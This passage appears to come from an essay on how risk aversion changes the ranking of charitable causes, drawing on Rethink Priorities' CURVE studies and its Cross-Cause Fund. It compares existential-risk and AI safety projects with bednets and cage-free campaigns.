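| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

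An earlier version of the table understated the conservative project's losses under weighted-linear utility. It listed a loss of between 100 and 1,000 units if the effects were long-lasting, and close to zero if they were shorter. The corrected losses are about 6,300 and 40 units, respectively. The other results kept the same pattern.

Both existential-risk projects beat every alternative under expected value and under REU applied to the world if their effects last 10,000 years or more. Rethink Priorities puts their lead over the next-best projects at 5 to 100 times. At the moderate level of risk aversion in the table, they lead by 6 to 16 times, compared with 25 to 63 times under expected value. Risk aversion about the world therefore reduced their lead, whereas it nearly doubled the safety gift's lead in the example of the two gifts. In both cases, whether risk aversion raises or lowers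 the lead depends on which states of the world the model includes and how probable they are.

If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the existential-risk projects roughly match the best animal projects in expected value. Under REU, the existential-risk projects rank below the cage-free campaigns but still above bednets.

### A small dislike of making no difference

Difference-making risk aversion reverses the ranking. Even a small amount makes the risky project worse than doing nothing, and the conservative project is better than doing nothing only when this aversion is low.

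Duffy explained these levels with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Someone who requires at least a 3% chance would not fund any of the existential-risk projects if they apply REU to the difference they make themselves.

That is fairly mild caution. For a risk function of the form pᵏ, a 3% threshold implies an exponent of about 1.31, because 0.03 raised to that power is about 0.01. With that exponent, the birdwatcher Sheila would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species as much as seeing 40 for certain. A 5% threshold, the moderate level in the table, implies an exponent of about 1.54.

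In the two-gift example, the same kind of risk aversion reduced the value of the safety gift but never made it negative. Duffy's projects can score below zero because they can backfire. With an exponent of 1.31, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe gets a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, while a small chance of causing an equally large loss gets a weight of about 1.31 times its probability. A project with that chance of success is then worse than doing nothing if its chance of causing a catastrophe is more than about 1 in 95 million, and nobody can estimate the side effects of a research grant or a policy campaign that precisely.

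The conservative project does far better if lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference. Even at the higher level of ambiguity aversion, its long-lasting version is then worth about 1,600 times as much as bednets, but it is worse than doing nothing if only an averted catastrophe counts. For such projects, a donor's view about what counts as a difference therefore matters more than their degree of caution. The risky project fails under either view once the donor is ambiguity-averse enough, because some of the assumptions imply that it raises the risk.

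Difference-making risk aversion also affects comparisons within a single cause. The road safety campaign and bednets have almost the same expected value, but the campaign will probably fail. Low to moderate risk aversion of this kind cuts the campaign's value relative to bednets by at least half.

Cage-free campaigns were the most reliable choice overall. They had negative value only at the highest level of risk aversion that Duffy tested under weighted-linear utility, and in the table they are worth at least 30 times as much as bednets under every theory. These results depend on hens' capacity for welfare, which Duffy estimated at an average of 29% of the human range if hens are sentient. If it were 1% to 4%, the campaigns would probably still beat bednets, but by less than a factor of ten. A totalist who counts animals and wants to be sure of doing good may therefore have a better alternative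 to AI safety than global health.

### What the design leaves out

Neither existential-risk project represents AI safety in particular, so a donor has to decide which one a given AI grant resembles. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the CURVE results, Clatterbuck (2024) offered some judgments that she warned were speculative. She considered work on AI governance and evaluations relatively safe, and a pause in AI development riskier because it might let malicious actors get ahead. She thought designing new abilities for AI agents would look worst to a risk-averse donor, despite its potentially high expected value.

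The model also can't test Pettigrew's argument, because its worst states include the loss of a valuable future but not a long, miserable future. In the model, preventing a catastrophe can only preserve something good, and a project can do harm only by making a catastrophe more likely. Duffy suggested adding future suffering to later versions. In the talk, Clatterbuck also warned against treating extinction as the worst case.

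A model with eight states also covers only a small part of what a totalist cares about. For weighted-linear utility, Duffy set the value of the rest of the world at zero because estimating it seemed intractable. We can't use a model that leaves out uncertainty about the rest of the world to determine whether Tarsney's dominance argument commits a risk-averse totalist to choosing the option with the higher expected value.

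Rethink Priorities describes many of the inputs as guesses or considered judgments. For example, Duffy gave shrimp an average 40% chance of being sentient and assumed that the ammonia project would cost about as much as stunning and be as likely to succeed. The model ignores indirect effects and treats each donation as a single small gift, so it doesn't show how quickly the value of further spending falls.

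The most important guess is how long the effects of existential-risk work last. Arvo Muñoz Morán, who wrote another CURVE report, thought a reduction in risk was unlikely to persist for more than 50 years. If that is right, even the shorter period in Duffy's model is too long. He also found that the value of the future could vary by a factor of 110 million. It is lowest if risk and value stay constant in each period, and highest if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous time and value later grows with the cube of time, perhaps because people settle space.

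Duffy tried to avoid this problem in a separate study by counting only the next three generations, or 120 to 180 years. Clatterbuck reports that bednets were then roughly as cost-effective as projects that reduce existential risk by less than 1.5 basis points (0.01% each) per billion dollars. Projects with much larger effects were 10 to 50 times better than bednets, or about 100 times better under the most favorable assumptions. Researchers usually say that an effective project achieves between 0.1 and 10 basis points. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety is 0.1, the bottom of that range. The enormous lead they calculate for AI safety therefore comes from later generations.

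### A defense of expected value

JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, praises the series but defends risk-neutral expected value. In JKM's view, risk aversion leads to plainly bad choices and doesn't even prevent fanaticism, the willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome. JKM accepts some uncertainty about which decision theory is right, and would average an action's value across the theories, weighted by confidence in each. JKM expects the very high value of existential-risk work under risk neutrality to dominate this average.

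Duffy's scores suggest that averaging across the theories favors an existential-risk project only if the project is unlikely to backfire or the donor is already fairly sure that risk neutrality is right. Suppose a donor is unsure whether to maximize expected value or apply REU to the difference they make, and treats the two theories' units as comparable. If the effects are long-lasting, the risky project gains about 100,000 units under the first theory and loses 200,000 under the second, so the donor would need to be more than two-thirds confident in expected value to prefer it to doing nothing. For the conservative project, which is less likely to backfire, about 14% confidence would be enough.

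JKM's other criticism is that CURVE analyzed existential-risk work too generally. A later catastrophe can undo the benefit of preventing an earlier one, because survival, unlike extinction, isn't permanent. Work that steers the world into a better permanent state instead of a worse one doesn't have this weakness. JKM suggests trying to influence who first develops AI with general human-level abilities, if that determines which values prevail, and raising moral concern for artificial minds before such minds become widespread. Both examples involve AI and concern the quality of the future, which Duffy's model left out.

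### How funders have responded

After the CURVE studies, Rethink Priorities announced that it would calculate REU and weighted-linear utility alongside expected value in its own decisions. Its leaders, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, argued that every available theory gives up some plausible principle. They thought disagreement among theories would stop mattering only if a person were unreasonably confident, possibly above 90%, in one theory or in a group of theories that agree in practice. Their rule of thumb was to look for options that do well under several theories and otherwise to spread resources among them.

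Other funders have diversified without adopting a formal theory of risk. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned some years ago to divide its money among worldviews. It expected to put about 10% into "straightforward charity," meaning the global health programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. This policy guarantees reliable programs a share even if a risk-neutral calculation would give them nothing.

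Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a more formal version of the same idea in May. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic-risk funds, including an AI safety fund run by Longview Philanthropy. The allocation comes from a model with 14 worldviews, each combining moral weights for people and animals, a discount for effects in the distant future, and an attitude to risk. A companion tool, the Donor Compass, lets donors enter their own assumptions.

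Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much one such assumption can matter. Its example is a worldview that counts only humans and gives some weight to the far future. A "Continuous Upside Skeptical" profile gives full weight to a fund's simulated results up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. The table compares the scores.

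| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

A risk-neutral donor with this worldview would give $10 million to biosecurity, while an upside-skeptical donor would give the full amount to GiveWell. The AI fund's score changes most between the two profiles. Its two scores imply that the outcomes the upside-skeptical profile discounts contribute about 25 times the fund's total expected value, and that the remaining outcomes add up to a loss almost as large. In this model, the expected value of AI safety funding is therefore a small difference between a large expected benefit and a large expected harm, so modest changes to the assumptions could make it negative.

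The profile also discounts the best simulated outcomes but counts the worst ones in full. Someone who doubts that a grant could do 10³² life-years of good has similar grounds for doubting that it could do that much harm, and discounting both extremes might make the score positive again. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the choice of threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would change the results. The current method also separates skepticism about extreme estimates from attitudes to risk, which is an improvement because a donor's attitude to risk doesn't determine whether they trust an estimate.

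The newer tool's risk profiles apply to the range of effects each fund might have. The risk-averse profiles penalize funds that might achieve nothing or do harm, so they represent difference-making risk aversion. Duffy's 2023 study also modeled aversion to bad states of the world, which can favor preventing extinction. A totalist with that aversion can't express it just by choosing a risk-averse profile in the newer tool.

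Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists several reasons for the fund not to give everything to AI safety. One is that even a little risk aversion, or doubt about our ability to predict the far future, makes a more diversified portfolio more rational. That is plausible for donors who want to be sure their own money does some good, but it doesn't follow for donors who are risk-averse about how the world turns out. Tarsney's and Buchak's results show that these donors may do better by giving everything to the charity with the highest expected value.

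How the model combines worldviews can matter as much as any attitude to risk. Suppose a donor is 80% confident in the upside-skeptical view above and 20% confident in the risk-neutral one. If the donor splits a $10 million budget between the views in those proportions, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, as JKM recommends, biosecurity gets the whole budget, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000. The Cross-Cause Fund takes a weighted average of the allocations from several such methods.

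In the discussion of the launch, a commenter put the share going to animal welfare at 46% and asked whether advances in AI might make such projects pointless. Davis replied on behalf of Rethink Priorities that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure he chose after informally asking several people who work on AI and on comparing causes. He said raising the cut to 90% would send little more to AI safety, partly because funding long shots still requires a certain attitude to risk. Duffy added that a donor with a very risk-averse worldview that gives even 1% weight to effects more than 500 years away might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds, because those funds could permanently damage the future. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, exclude all effects beyond 100 years.

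Another commenter, Nick Laing, worried that the research team's background leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which could bias a model with so many subjective inputs. Davis disputed that description of the team and asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong. That is hard to do without knowing which inputs matter most, and Rethink Priorities was still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund's home page, expresses less confidence in how the fund divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk than in the rest of the allocation, because that split depends on very uncertain estimates of how much risk each poses.

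Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round of grants, following the model's recommended split.
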